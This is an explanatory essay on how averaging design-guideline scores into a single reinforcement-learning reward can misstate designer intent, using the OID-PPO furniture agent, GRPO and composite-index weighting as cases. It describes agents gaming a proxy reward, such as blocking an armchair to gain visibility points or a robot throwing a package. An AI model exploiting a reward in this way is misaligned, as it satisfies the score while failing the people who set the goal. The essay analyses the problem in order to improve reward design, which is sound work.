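# How averaging design guidelines into one reward can misstate what the designer wants

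## From design guidelines to a single reward

An averaged guideline reward is a single score that developers use to train a software agent to design room layouts, slides, dashboards, graphics or text. They start from a list of guidelines, such as "keep the paths clear" or "use readable type". They write a formula that scores a design on each guideline, put all the scores on the same bounded scale, and take the plain average. The agent then learns by trial and error to produce designs with a high average.

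Several recent systems work this way. In *OID-PPO*, Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to furnish rooms, using the average of six guideline scores as the reward. *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* (2026), from Peking University and Alibaba, describes a slide generator whose reward is the unweighted mean of five scores, for aspect ratio, whitespace, absence of colliding elements, visual balance and font readability. Developers of language models do something similar with rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer should contain. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the standard rubric reward is a normalised weighted sum of separate scores for each criterion.

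The design with the best average may not be the one the designer wanted. Whether it is depends on assumptions that are easy to miss in such a short formula, and stating them requires a little background in reinforcement learning.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent to make a sequence of decisions. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard account, in which the agent interacts with an environment. The state is the situation the agent faces. For an agent that places furniture, this is the room with the pieces already in it. An action is what the agent does next, such as putting the bed against the far wall. The policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. A reward function assigns a number, the reward, to each action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish, here the furnishing of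 one room.

The agent's aim is a high total over the episode, so a step that earns little now may still be worth taking. The return is that total, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The subscripts mark time steps, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return, which averages over any chance in the policy and the environment. When an agent delivers a whole design at once and receives one reward for it, the return is that reward.

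Both the slide generator and a graphic-design system discussed below use variants of group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, part of the documentation for the TRL training library, describes the procedure. The model produces a group of outputs for the same task, and each output gets a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and, by default, divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes outputs that scored above the mean more likely and those below it less likely. If four slides earn 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the mean is 0.65, and the policy shifts towards slides like the last two.

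### Why the algorithm needs one number

That procedure only works if the outputs can be ranked. In *GDB-Reward*, Deganutti, Mehta and colleagues (2026) point out that reinforcement learning for graphic design needs a scalar reward, a single number that can rank the candidates, but does not need an objective whose slope one can calculate.

Scoring a design against several guidelines gives a list of scores, called its reward profile. Suppose layout A scores 0.9 for clear paths and 0.3 for visual balance, while layout B scores 0.6 and 0.7. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) defines one policy as dominating another if it is no worse on any objective and strictly better on at least one. By the same test, neither layout dominates the other, because each scores higher on one guideline. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that there is a clear notion of the best policy when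 there is a single reward. With several rewards, there is only a Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy dominates, and choosing among them requires another criterion.

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning study methods that keep the rewards separate. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* reports that designers more often scalarise the rewards, which means combining them into one number, for instance by a weighted sum. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes that with fixed weights the problem is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning on the summed reward. This holds because the expected return of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the expected returns. A developer can therefore use a standard algorithm unchanged, but an algorithm that receives only the sum has no access to the separate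 rewards behind it.

Researchers disagree about how much a single number can express. The reward hypothesis, formulated by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the requirements a set of goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting it outright. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a scalar reward can encode only goals that exclude incomparability and incommensurability. This rules out the preferences of a designer who finds a calm but cramped room neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as an airy but awkward one. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) replies to Silver and colleagues, who had pointed out that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and disputes their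 preference for scalar methods as the more general solution.

This dispute matters less for averaging than it may seem to, because even if some number ranks designs exactly as the designer would, that number need not be the average of the guideline scores.

### From a guideline to a partial reward

A partial reward is a number that scores how well a design meets one guideline. Take the guideline that people should be able to get at the furniture. Yoon and colleagues give each piece an access area, the floor space around it that a person needs in order to use it. They then measure what fraction of that area other furniture covers, leaving out functional partners such as a desk's own chair. If b is the average blocked fraction over all the pieces, the partial reward is

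r = 1 − 2b

A room with nothing blocked scores 1, and a room with every access area fully covered scores −1. If one of four pieces has half its access area blocked, b is 0.125 and the room scores 0.75.

Other guidelines start from less convenient measurements. Deganutti and colleagues mix colour distances, text-recognition accuracy, aesthetic ratings and counts of components, and convert each to a score between 0 and 1:

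- For colour, they measure the average distance m between the colours in the specification and the nearest dominant colours in the image, and score it as e^(−m/20). A perfect match scores 1 and a distance of 20 scores about 0.37.
- For text, they run character recognition on the image and compare the result with the words that should be there. The accuracy already lies between 0 and 1.
- An aesthetic model's rating from 1 to 10 maps onto the range in a straight line, so that 5.5 becomes 0.5.
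- For the number of components, the score is 1 minus the counting error, with a floor at 0.

Some developers use a range from −1 to 1 and others from 0 to 1. The choice doesn't affect the ranking as long as they rescale every term in the same way.

The composite reward is the single number that results from combining the partial rewards. For k guidelines with scores r₁ to rₖ, the plain average is

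R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) / k

It is a special case of the weighted sum

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

in which every coefficient w, the term's nominal weight, equals 1/k. In the example above, layout A averages 0.6 and layout B averages 0.65, so the agent learns to prefer B. With a weight of 0.7 on clear paths and 0.3 on balance, A would win by 0.72 to 0.63. Rubric rewards follow the same pattern with cruder scores: in the version that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes, each criterion earns 0 or 1, and a criterion for something the answer should avoid carries a negative weight.

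Equal weights still depend on what counts as one guideline. Deganutti and colleagues divide the weight equally among three groups of metrics and then equally within each group. The perceptual group is the largest, so each of its five metrics gets a weight of 0.05, while each of the four metrics on rendering and layout gets 0.125.

### Designer intent and the choice of equal weights

Designer intent means which finished designs the designer would choose or accept on reflection. The agent optimises the composite reward, a measurable proxy for that intent.

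*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) formally separates the reward function R, on which a learning algorithm trains a policy, from a score function S, which measures how well the policy's behaviour fits the designer's instruction. R is good if the policy trained on it does well on S. In one of the paper's robotics tasks, the robot is instructed to walk up to a package and push it to a target. A reward based mainly on the package reaching the target may teach the robot to throw it.

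Lee and colleagues describe designing rewards by hand as slow, brittle and full of trial and error, because one number must combine several objectives that often compete. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* cites earlier work in which small changes to the objectives' weights drastically changed behaviour. To tune the weights, a developer must train an agent, look at what it does, change a weight and train again.

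Equal weights avoid all this. They are simple to write down and explain, and *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* recommends its unweighted reward as a transparent objective. They also suit a designer who has a list of guidelines but no agreed ranking of them. Design handbooks seldom specify how much extra whitespace would justify a given loss of balance, and experienced designers may well disagree about it. Software also often applies equal weights when nobody chooses any. For example, leaving the weights blank in the *GRPO Trainer* settings gives every reward function the same weight.

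Equal weights also have some experimental support. Deganutti and colleagues retrained their system with about 90% of the weight on the rendering and layout metrics. Text accuracy fell from 0.709 to 0.648 despite its larger weight, and both component-count scores also fell. Among the favoured metrics, only colour accuracy improved, from 0.468 to 0.491. The researchers conclude that tuning the weights by hand is largely redundant and occasionally harmful. The comparison covers one alternative set of weights and one random seed, so it supports little beyond using equal weights as a sensible default in that system.

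### The argument for averaging

Convenience alone would not justify trusting the result. The case for trusting it comes down to six premises and a conclusion:

1. Each partial reward ranks designs as its guideline does.
2. A common bound puts the partial rewards on a common scale.
3. The guidelines trade off against one another at one constant rate, whatever their levels.
4. Every partial reward still gives a signal where the optimiser is working.
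5. Together the guidelines cover what the designer wants.
6. Agreement between the composite reward and the designer's intent survives strong optimisation.

Therefore the design with the highest average is the one the designer wants.

Premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 would matter even if someone just used the average to choose among a few finished designs. Premises 4 and 6 matter only because an agent trains on the average.

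Premise 1 applies to each guideline separately and constrains only the order of scores. If one layout has clearer paths than another, its path score must be higher, but the premise doesn't specify by how much. Yoon and colleagues prove one case of this. They show that a layout in which every piece of furniture is reachable from a door scores higher on their pathway term than an otherwise identical layout with an unreachable piece. The premise extends this to every pair of designs where one follows the guideline better than the other.

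Adding scores requires a common scale as well as a correct order. For example, averaging a colour distance with a percentage of correctly rendered words would make no sense. Yoon and colleagues reason that since all six of their terms lie between −1 and 1, the mean is a composite "on a consistent scale", and Deganutti and colleagues also list a common scale among the properties a reward must have. On its strongest reading, premise 2 requires the steps to match as well as the endpoints, so a rise of 0.1 in one score has to represent as much improvement as a rise of 0.1 in another.

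Under a plain average, a gain of 0.1 in clear paths offsets a loss of 0.1 in balance, whether balance falls from 0.9 to 0.8 or from 0.2 to 0.1. Premise 3 is that the designer would accept both exchanges. The JRC's *Step 6* (2019), training material from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on building composite indicators, describes the arithmetic mean as assuming "perfect (and constant) substitutability". It also warns that weights in such a formula are rates of exchange and not measures of importance. Deganutti and colleagues defend the assumption for graphic design, arguing that their metrics capture "complementary, not mandatory" properties. They say that multiplying the scores would penalize an isolated weakness too heavily, and that taking the lowest score would let one bad metric dominate the training.

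The need for premise 4 is easiest to see in GRPO. The slide generator samples eight attempts at each task. If all eight earn the same font score, that score raises every reward and the group's mean by the same amount, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward. The agent therefore learns from a guideline only while its current designs score differently on it. Deganutti and colleagues cite preserving the contribution of every metric as an advantage of the weighted average.

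Premise 5, coverage, is about the list as a whole, not any single formula on it. Deganutti and colleagues chose metrics that together would capture aspects of quality no single metric could. Coverage makes the stronger claim that anything missing from the list either does not matter to the designer or improves along with what is on it.

Premise 6 concerns the designs that training eventually finds. A developer writes the formulas with ordinary designs in mind, and for those the average may match the designer's judgement very well. But training searches for whatever scores highest, which may be unlike anything the developer considered, and the average has to match the designer's judgement there too. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target, is the familiar reason to doubt that it will.

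## An interior-design agent that averages six guidelines

OID-PPO, the furniture-placing agent of Yoon and colleagues, is a useful test case because the paper gives a formula for every term in the reward. Two papers from 2011 had already built cost functions from interior-design guidelines, with weights set by hand. *Interactive Furniture Layout Using Interior Design Guidelines*, by Merrell, Schkufza and colleagues, used weights between 1 and 4, and *Make it Home*, by Yu, Yeung and colleagues, used weights between 0.01 and 10. Yoon and colleagues give all six of their terms the same weight.

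### How the agent furnishes a room

The agent places one piece of furniture at a time, starting with the largest. At each step it receives a map of the occupied floor and descriptions of the current piece and the next one. It then chooses a position anywhere in the room and one of four orientations, a quarter turn apart. The episode ends when the last piece is in place.

The policy outputs the centre and width of a normal distribution and draws the placement from it at random, which keeps the agent trying new arrangements. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (the PPO in the name), raises the probability of placements that turned out better than expected. It also limits how far one update can shift the policy, which keeps learning stable.

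The agent receives a penalty of −10 for an invalid placement, separate from the average. This is far below anything the six terms can produce, so the agent has a strong reason to avoid such placements. Yoon and colleagues call a layout with a blocked entrance infeasible, but a blocked doorway lowers only one of the six terms, and higher scores on the other five can offset the loss.

The paper also contains a theorem that, under certain conditions, including a bounded reward and enough exploration, training converges to a policy that is locally optimal for its objective. The theorem is about how well the agent maximises the composite reward, so it would hold even if that reward ranked rooms badly.

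### The six partial rewards

Four of the terms are functional and two are visual:

- **Pairing** scores how closely and how neatly the members of a functional pair stand together. The developer names the pairs in advance, for example a desk and its chair, or a bed and its side table.
- **Accessibility** is the term 1 − 2b described earlier, where b is the average blocked fraction of the pieces' access areas.
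- **Visibility** depends on which way each piece faces. A piece scores 1 if it faces directly away from its nearest wall, 0 if it faces along the wall and −1 if it faces into it. The term is the average over all pieces.
- **Pathway** depends on whether a person can walk from the door to each piece. A piece that nobody can reach scores −1. A reachable piece scores 1 − 2e^(−d²), where d is its distance from the door as a fraction of the room's diagonal. This term is also an average over all pieces.
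- **Balance** compares the furniture's centre of mass with the centre of the room, and the spread of the furniture with a reference variance.
- **Alignment** combines a factor for how near each piece is to a wall with a factor for its angle to that wall.

A guideline's name can mislead readers about what its score measures. In Yu and colleagues' system, a television loses visibility points when another object stands in front of its screen. But in OID-PPO, a television with its back to the wall gets the full visibility score even if a wardrobe hides it from the sofa. The wardrobe would affect the accessibility term only if it stood close enough to cover the television's access area.

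The pathway formula is also odd because its score rises with distance from the door. A reachable chair scores −0.83 at 0.3 diagonals and −0.56 at 0.5 diagonals. One would expect a term for clear routes to depend only on whether the routes are clear, and perhaps on how direct they are.

### What the experiments measured

Yoon and colleagues tested the agent in square, rectangular, L-shaped and U-shaped rooms with four, six or eight pieces of furniture. They compared it with three other reinforcement-learning algorithms (DDPG, TD3 and soft actor-critic, or SAC) and with two methods that search for each layout from scratch. The search methods did poorly. In a square room with six pieces, the Metropolis-Hastings sampler reached a reward of 0.214 in 95 seconds and the particle-swarm method 0.259 in 151 seconds, while OID-PPO reached 0.945 in under 5 seconds.

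SAC was the closest competitor:

| Room | Agent | 4 pieces | 6 pieces | 8 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | OID-PPO | 0.971 | 0.945 | 0.938 |
| | SAC | 0.903 | 0.891 | 0.831 |
| Rectangular | OID-PPO | 0.962 | 0.941 | 0.932 |
| | SAC | 0.908 | 0.894 | 0.834 |
| L-shaped | OID-PPO | 0.904 | 0.852 | 0.803 |
| | SAC | 0.865 | 0.852 | 0.785 |
| U-shaped | OID-PPO | 0.893 | 0.801 | 0.746 |
| | SAC | 0.852 | 0.842 | 0.774 |

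In the paper's results, OID-PPO achieves the highest reward in nine of the twelve settings, ties with SAC in one and trails SAC in two, both U-shaped rooms. The paper nevertheless describes OID-PPO as consistently achieving the highest reward.

A larger limitation is that the comparison uses the same reward that OID-PPO trains to maximise, and the paper treats a high reward as evidence of a high-quality layout. The figures show that OID-PPO is usually the better optimiser, but they can't show that its rooms are better, because that depends on whether the composite reward ranks rooms correctly. If it ranked a room with a blocked chair above a room without one, a stronger optimiser would find the blocked room more reliably and get a higher score in the table.

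Earlier researchers evaluated their agents against external standards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Producing Furniture Layout in Indoor Scenes*, Di and Yu (2021) also trained an agent on a weighted sum of terms, but they scored its layouts by their overlap with professional designers' layouts of the same rooms.

Merrell and colleagues asked 18 people with no design training to furnish rooms with and without the system's suggestions. Two professional designers then compared 334 pairs of the resulting layouts without knowing which had been made with suggestions. They significantly preferred the layouts made with suggestions in four of the five test rooms. This is good evidence that the guidelines help, but it doesn't validate the cost function as a measure of finished rooms, because people chose among the suggestions and then usually adjusted the one they picked.

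Yu and colleagues showed 25 volunteers pairs of rooms, one furnished by their software and one by a human designer, and asked which they would rather live or work in. The volunteers had no significant preference for 18 of the 21 synthesised rooms. With so few volunteers, a real preference could have gone undetected, and a second statistical analysis found evidence of no difference for only 10 of the 21. The study was more informative about the weights. Volunteers noticed the removal of the orientation terms more readily than the removal of the distance terms, and Yu and colleagues took this as a reason to give orientation more weight. Comparing rooms on the training reward could not have shown which change volunteers noticed more.

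Merrell and colleagues also halved and doubled each weight in turn and found that this mainly changed the order of the suggested layouts, while the suggestions themselves stayed much the same. This seems to support choosing weights casually when the user sees many layouts. Their system offers 36, so the user can still pick a good one that is ranked tenth. A trained agent that delivers only one room would deliver a different design if the new weights changed which layout ranked first.

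### What happened when the researchers removed a term

Yoon and colleagues also retrained the agent with parts of the reward switched off, in a square room with six pieces of furniture. They report these results as pictures of layouts with short descriptions. The paper's numerical ablations concern the agent's architecture instead. Placing small furniture first lowered the reward from 0.945 to 0.867, and removing the encoding of the room's layout lowered it to 0.512.

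With all four functional terms off, furniture blocked the entrance and the pairs came apart, although the room stayed visually balanced. With both visual terms off, the room was usable but cluttered and lopsided. Removing single terms had narrower effects:

| Term removed | Resulting layout |
|---|---|
| Pairing | Better balance, but the desk and chair stand apart |
| Accessibility | Slightly better balance, but the wardrobe obstructs the bookshelf |
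| Visibility | Furniture faces the walls |
| Pathway | The entrance is blocked, although each piece is accessible |
| Balance | The furniture's centre shifts away from the room's centre |
| Alignment | Furniture stands away from the walls and wastes space |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that the six terms are distinct and complementary. The pictures support the claim that they are distinct, since removing any one of them produced a recognisable fault in that room. They show less clearly that the terms are complementary. Balance improved when the agent no longer had to keep pairs together, and also when it no longer had to keep access areas free. Balance therefore conflicted with both of those guidelines, and the full reward traded them off at whatever rate the formulas happened to imply.

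An ablation also tests less than a designer would want to know, because it only compares a term at its normal weight with no term at all. If a blocked entrance appears only when the pathway term is off, then the term is strong enough to prevent that blockage in that room. But a layout satisfying all six guidelines was available there, so even a small incentive would have been enough. To work out whether the term would still prevent a blockage that improved the scores on other guidelines, one needs to know how much each term's value can change.

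### How far each term can move

Yoon and colleagues state that all six terms range from −1 to 1, but not every formula has that range. The figures below are calculated from the formulas as printed in the August 2025 preprint, and Yoon and colleagues do not report them. They are outer limits, and a particular room may allow a narrower range.

| Term | Attainable range | What sets the limits |
|---|---|---|
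| Pairing | 0 to 2 | The printed formula exceeds the stated maximum of 1 |
| Accessibility | −1 to 1 | Every access area fully covered, or every one free |
| Visibility | −1 to 1 | Every piece faces its nearest wall, or every piece faces away |
| Pathway | −1 to 0.26 | No piece can be more than one diagonal from the door |
| Balance | −0.22 to 1 | The formula stays above about −0.22 even for badly unbalanced rooms |
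| Alignment | 0 to 1 | The term has no negative values |

Only accessibility and visibility use the whole stated range and stay inside it. Pairing runs from 0 to 2, which exceeds the bound of 1. A missing factor of one half would explain this, and restoring it would give a range of 0 to 1. The larger range doesn't affect the convergence theorem, which needs the reward to be bounded, but not necessarily by 1. It does affect the average, because pairing can add twice as much to the composite as alignment can, although both have a nominal weight of one sixth.

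The pathway score can't exceed 1 − 2/e, or 0.26, which is its value when d is 1, the greatest distance possible in a rectangular room. Few rooms allow a score close to that. In a square room with the door in the middle of a wall, the farthest corner is 0.79 diagonals away, so even a piece in that corner would score −0.07. Every layout of such a room gets a negative pathway score, including layouts in which a person can walk freely to everything.

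This makes the scores hard to compare across terms. If every piece is reachable and stands half a diagonal from the door, the pathway term is −0.56, even though the paths are clear. A room with all its furniture heaped in one corner gets a smaller penalty on the balance term, where it can't score below about −0.22.

Some of the reported rewards also look too high for these ranges. If the missing half is restored to pairing, the six maxima add up to 5.26, so the average cannot exceed 0.88, yet eight of OID-PPO's twelve reported rewards do. If pairing is left as printed, the ceiling rises to 1.04, but the best reported reward, 0.971, would still be hard to reach. Even with the other five terms at their maxima, the furniture would have to stand about 0.73 diagonals from the door, which is hard to reconcile with a balanced room.

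Two possible explanations are that the reported figure adds up rewards over the steps of an episode and that the code differs from the printed formulas. So the calculations below use the published reward, which is what another developer would copy, but which may differ from the one used in the reported experiments.

### Blocking a chair to turn a bed

In a room with n pieces of furniture, an armchair stands 0.3 of the room's diagonal from the door, or about 1.9 metres if the room is 4 by 5 metres. A single bed lies lengthwise against a wall. If the bed's front is its foot, it faces along the wall and contributes nothing to visibility. The agent could turn the bed 90 degrees, so that its head is against the wall and its foot points into the room. The bed would then face away from the wall, but its foot would block the only route to the armchair.

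The quarter turn raises the bed's visibility score from 0 to 1. Since the term is an average over n pieces, visibility rises by

1/n

The armchair's pathway score falls from 1 − 2e^(−0.09) to −1, so the pathway term falls by

2(1 − e^(−0.09))/n ≈ 0.17/n

The gain is about six times the loss. Both terms have the same weight in the composite, so if the other four terms don't change, the agent gets a higher reward by turning the bed and cutting off the chair. With six pieces, the average rises by about 0.023. Turning the bed would still raise the average if it cut off five pieces at that distance.

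The price of a blocked piece depends entirely on how far it is from the door:

| Distance from door (diagonals) | Loss in the pathway term, times n |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 |
| 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 1.26 |

The quarter turn scores higher whenever the blocked piece is less than 0.83 room diagonals from the door. In the 4-by-5-metre room, that distance is 5.3 metres, which is longer than either wall. If the door is in a corner, only a piece close to the opposite corner is far enough away to change the result. In a square room with the door in the middle of a wall, no piece can be far enough away.

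Probably no designer intended this trade-off. A designer might accept a bed that faces along the wall, as many single beds do, but probably not an armchair that nobody can reach. There is also no obvious reason why an unreachable chair near the door should matter so much less than one at the far end of the room.

The accessibility term can sometimes prevent the bad swap. Covering a piece's whole access area subtracts 2/n, more than the quarter turn adds. In the example, the swap no longer raises the reward once the foot of the bed covers about 41% of the armchair's access area. But furniture can block the route to a piece without standing near that piece. The ablation without the pathway term produced a room with a blocked entrance, even though each piece was individually accessible.

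The example is also limited because it compares only two layouts, and the agent can choose from many more. A roomy bedroom will usually allow a third layout that beats both, with the bed facing away from the wall and the aisle open. The exchange rate between guidelines matters when space is too tight for any layout to satisfy them all. The lowest reported reward, 0.746, comes from the U-shaped room with eight pieces, where such conflicts are most likely. Yoon and colleagues don't break that figure down by term, so readers can't tell which guidelines the agent sacrificed.

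### Why the pathway proof does not protect the average

Yoon and colleagues' proof that cutting off a piece in an otherwise identical layout lowers the pathway term is still correct. For the printed formula, this follows because 1 − 2e^(−d²) is greater than −1 at any distance d above zero.

The result holds only when the layouts are "otherwise identical". Furniture blocks a route because something has moved or turned, and that movement usually changes other scores too. The proof shows that blocking a piece lowers one term. To guarantee that reachable layouts have a higher average, that drop would have to exceed any total gain in the other five terms from the same change, and the bed example shows that it does not.

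The guarantee is limited even within the pathway term. If two chairs are both reachable and both 0.3 diagonals from the door, their scores add up to −1.66. Moving one to 0.5 diagonals, where it is still reachable but cuts off the other, changes the scores to −0.56 and −1, which add up to −1.56. The pathway term has gone up, although one chair is now unreachable.

So premise 1, that each partial reward ranks designs as its guideline does, fails here before any averaging. This is a term error, and the developer could correct it by giving every reachable piece the same score. If a reachable piece scored 1 and an unreachable one −1, blocking a piece would lower the term by 2/n at any distance, and the swap with the bed would no longer raise the reward. The repaired term would rank rooms by how much of the furniture people can reach. But a change that blocked a chair could still raise the overall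 reward if it gained more than 2/n elsewhere.

### Furniture against the walls

Both visual terms can score higher when furniture stands at the edge of the room, which is hard to tell from their names.

In the alignment term, this comes from the restriction to quarter turns. The angle factor is at its maximum of 1 whenever a piece is parallel or perpendicular to its nearest wall. In a rectangular room, a piece that turns only in steps of 90 degrees is always one or the other, so the factor is always 1 and the term measures only distance to the wall. The same holds in the L-shaped and U-shaped rooms, since Yoon and colleagues assume that all walls run along the two axes.

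Merrell and colleagues use an angle term with the same property. It is based on the cosine of four times the angle between a piece and its nearest wall, which equals 1 at every quarter turn. However, their software can rotate furniture by any amount, so the term is useful for tasks such as straightening a crooked sofa. The term doesn't include distance, so a sofa in the middle of the floor can be perfectly aligned in their system, whereas in OID-PPO it loses points for being far from a wall.

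The balance term's preference for the walls comes from its reference variance. Variance here measures how widely the furniture is spread, as its mean squared distance from the centre of the room. Take a square room with sides of length L. If furniture covers the floor evenly, the mean squared distance along each axis is L²/12, and the two axes together give

L²/12 + L²/12 = L²/6

Now suppose that all the furniture lies along the four walls, spread evenly and thin enough to ignore its depth. Along the horizontal axis, the half on the left and right walls is at a distance of L/2, with a square of L²/4. The half on the other two walls is evenly spread, with a mean square of L²/12. The average of those is L²/6, and the vertical axis gives the same, for a total of

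L²/6 + L²/6 = L²/3

The reference variance in the balance formula equals this second figure, which is twice the variance of evenly spread furniture. A room with furniture all round the edge and an empty middle therefore meets the target, but an evenly furnished room does not.

Real furniture has depth, which strengthens the effect. Suppose the room is 4 metres square and each piece is treated as a point mass at its centre, 0.3 metres from the wall. Pieces spread evenly along the walls have a variance of 3.85 square metres, compared with the reference value of 5.33. To reach the reference value, the agent would have to move furniture from the middle of each wall into the corners.

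The ablations suggest that alignment has more influence than balance. Most of the furniture stayed along the walls when the balance term was removed, but it moved away from them when the alignment term was removed. These results come from one room with six pieces of furniture, and the two terms' relative influence may differ elsewhere.

Whether this is a fault depends on the furniture. Yu and colleagues give a bookshelf in the centre of a room as an example of a misplaced object, and in a small bedroom most pieces do belong at the edge. Their system learns from furnished examples how far each type of object usually stands from the wall, whereas OID-PPO applies one rule to every type. Merrell and colleagues, who consulted design manuals and interviewed four professionals, describe pushing large furniture against the walls as an amateur's rule of thumb that often produces rooms that work badly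 and look unbalanced.

The problem is clearest in a living room. Merrell and colleagues include a conversation term, which is highest when seats face each other and are four to eight feet apart. In a room 6 metres across, two armchairs against opposite walls might have their centres 5.1 metres (about 17 feet) apart. That is more than twice the upper limit, and the people in them would have to raise their voices. OID-PPO has no conversation term, so unless the developer has listed the armchairs as a functional pair, the alignment term rewards the agent for moving them apart and no other term rewards it for bringing them back together.

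## Why equal weights do not give equal influence

In OID-PPO, pairing and alignment have the same weight but different influence. A term's influence is how much it changes the composite reward across the designs the agent can produce, which depends on both its weight and how much its score varies across those designs.

Premise 2, that a common bound puts the partial rewards on a common scale, does not account for this variation. A bound sets the lowest and highest scores a formula may give, but the scores of real designs may span all of that range or only a small part of it. *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, by Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo, describes the same problem in indices that rank countries and universities. Even if every variable runs from 0 to 1, one with a small variance can have almost no effect on the index unless it has nearly all the weight.

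### Measuring influence

To measure influence, a developer can take a sample of designs, such as a batch from the current policy, and work out how much of the variation in the composite comes from each term. The variance of a score is its average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of that. The covariance of two scores is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. For an average of k terms, the variance share of term i is

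Cov(rᵢ/k, R) / Var(R)

The shares add up to 1, because the pieces rᵢ/k add up to R. When the terms are independent, each share is simply the term's own variance divided by the sum of all the variances. Here is an example with three independent terms and equal weights:

| Term | Standard deviation | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear paths | 0.4 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Visual balance | 0.1 | 0.01 | 5.6% |
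| Alignment | 0.1 | 0.01 | 5.6% |

The path score varies four times as much as either of the others, and its share of the average's variance is sixteen times as large because variance is based on squared differences. If the scores follow normal distributions and two designs are drawn at random, the one with the better path score has the higher average about 89% of the time, while the one with the better balance score has the higher average only 58% of the time.

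### Counting one concern twice

Correlation between terms can also make their influence unequal, even when every term has the same spread. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013) give the example of a university dean who averages scores for publications, teaching and administrative work. The three scores have equal variances, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications. The squared correlation with the overall score is then 0.66 for teaching and 0.23 for publications, so a researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as research.

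Publications account for 23% of the variance, and teaching and administration account for 39% each. If the correlation between teaching and administration rose to 1, they would be the same measurement counted twice, and together they would account for 80% of the variance.

A developer can easily make the average count one preference twice by accident, for instance by adding a second readability formula because the first seems unreliable. This may also happen in OID-PPO, where the balance and alignment terms can both reward furniture at the edge of the room.

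A negative correlation can make a guideline's share of the variance negative. Suppose an average has two equally weighted guidelines, whose scores have standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.1 and a correlation of −0.8. Their variance shares are 121% and −21%. Paruolo and colleagues object to this kind of measure because a negative number can't be a portion of the variance. For a reward, though, the negative share is a useful warning that, among these designs, the ones with a higher average tend to do worse on the second guideline, even though its weight is positive.

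### Stated and actual importance in six indices

Paruolo and colleagues prefer a measure called the correlation ratio. It is the fraction by which the composite's variance would fall, on average, if one could hold a single variable fixed:

Sᵢ = Var(E[R | rᵢ]) / Var(R)

Here E[R | rᵢ] is the mean composite among cases with the same score on variable i. The ratio lies between 0 and 1 and, unlike an ordinary correlation, also detects curved relationships. When variables overlap, their ratios can add up to more than 1.

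They calculated it for six published indices:

| Index | Stated weights | Correlation ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 2009 | Life expectancy 33%, literacy 22%, school enrolment 11%, GDP per capita 33% | 0.80, 0.78, 0.81, 0.84 |
| Human Development Index, 2010 | One third each for health, education and income | 0.84, 0.87, 0.90 |
| Index of African Governance | 20% for each of five areas | 0.76 for the rule of law, 0.50 to 0.63 for the others |
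| Sustainable Society Index | The same weight for "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world" | 0.64 and 0.06 |
| Times Higher Education Supplement ranking | Recruiters' opinions 10%, teacher-student ratio 20% | 0.54 and 0.21 |
| Shanghai university ranking | 10% or 20% for each of six indicators | 0.65 to 0.88 |

Equal weights gave roughly equal influence to the three parts of the 2010 Human Development Index, which have similar variances and correlations. That edition multiplied the parts together, but Paruolo and colleagues found that a plain average would have been balanced too. In the Sustainable Society Index, two areas with the same weight differed tenfold in their correlation ratios, because some of the index's areas are negatively correlated with others.

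Unequal weights can also produce nearly equal influence. The developers of the 2009 Human Development Index gave GDP per capita three times the weight of school enrolment, but the two had nearly the same influence on the index, as measured by the correlation ratio. All four indicators rank countries in much the same way, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.81, so Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic".

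Adjusting the weights cannot always fix such mismatches. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would give each variable its stated importance, with importance measured by squared correlations. They left out the 2010 Human Development Index, which was already balanced and isn't a weighted sum. In four of the other five indices, the solution required at least one negative weight, so no set of non-negative weights could achieve the stated importance. One of the four was the Index of African Governance, whose developers simply wanted its five areas to be equally important.

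Suppose, for example, that the scores for three guidelines, clear paths, balance and alignment, have equal variances. Clear paths has a correlation of 0.7 with each of the other two, which have a correlation of 0.2 with each other. For all three to correlate equally with the composite, the weights must be −0.5 for clear paths and 0.75 for each of the others. The agent would then lose reward for clearing a path. Even a weight of zero would be too high, because clear paths would still have a correlation of 0.90 with the composite, compared with 0.77 for balance and alignment, the only guidelines left in it.

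This also shows a limit of applying correlation-based measures to rewards. A term with zero weight has no effect on the composite, even if the two are highly correlated. That may not matter for ranking countries, whose statistics are already fixed. But an agent might discover designs that are balanced and aligned but have blocked paths, and the reward would not discourage them. A high correlation therefore describes only the current designs, so it does not justify dropping a guideline.

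### A weight means little without its range

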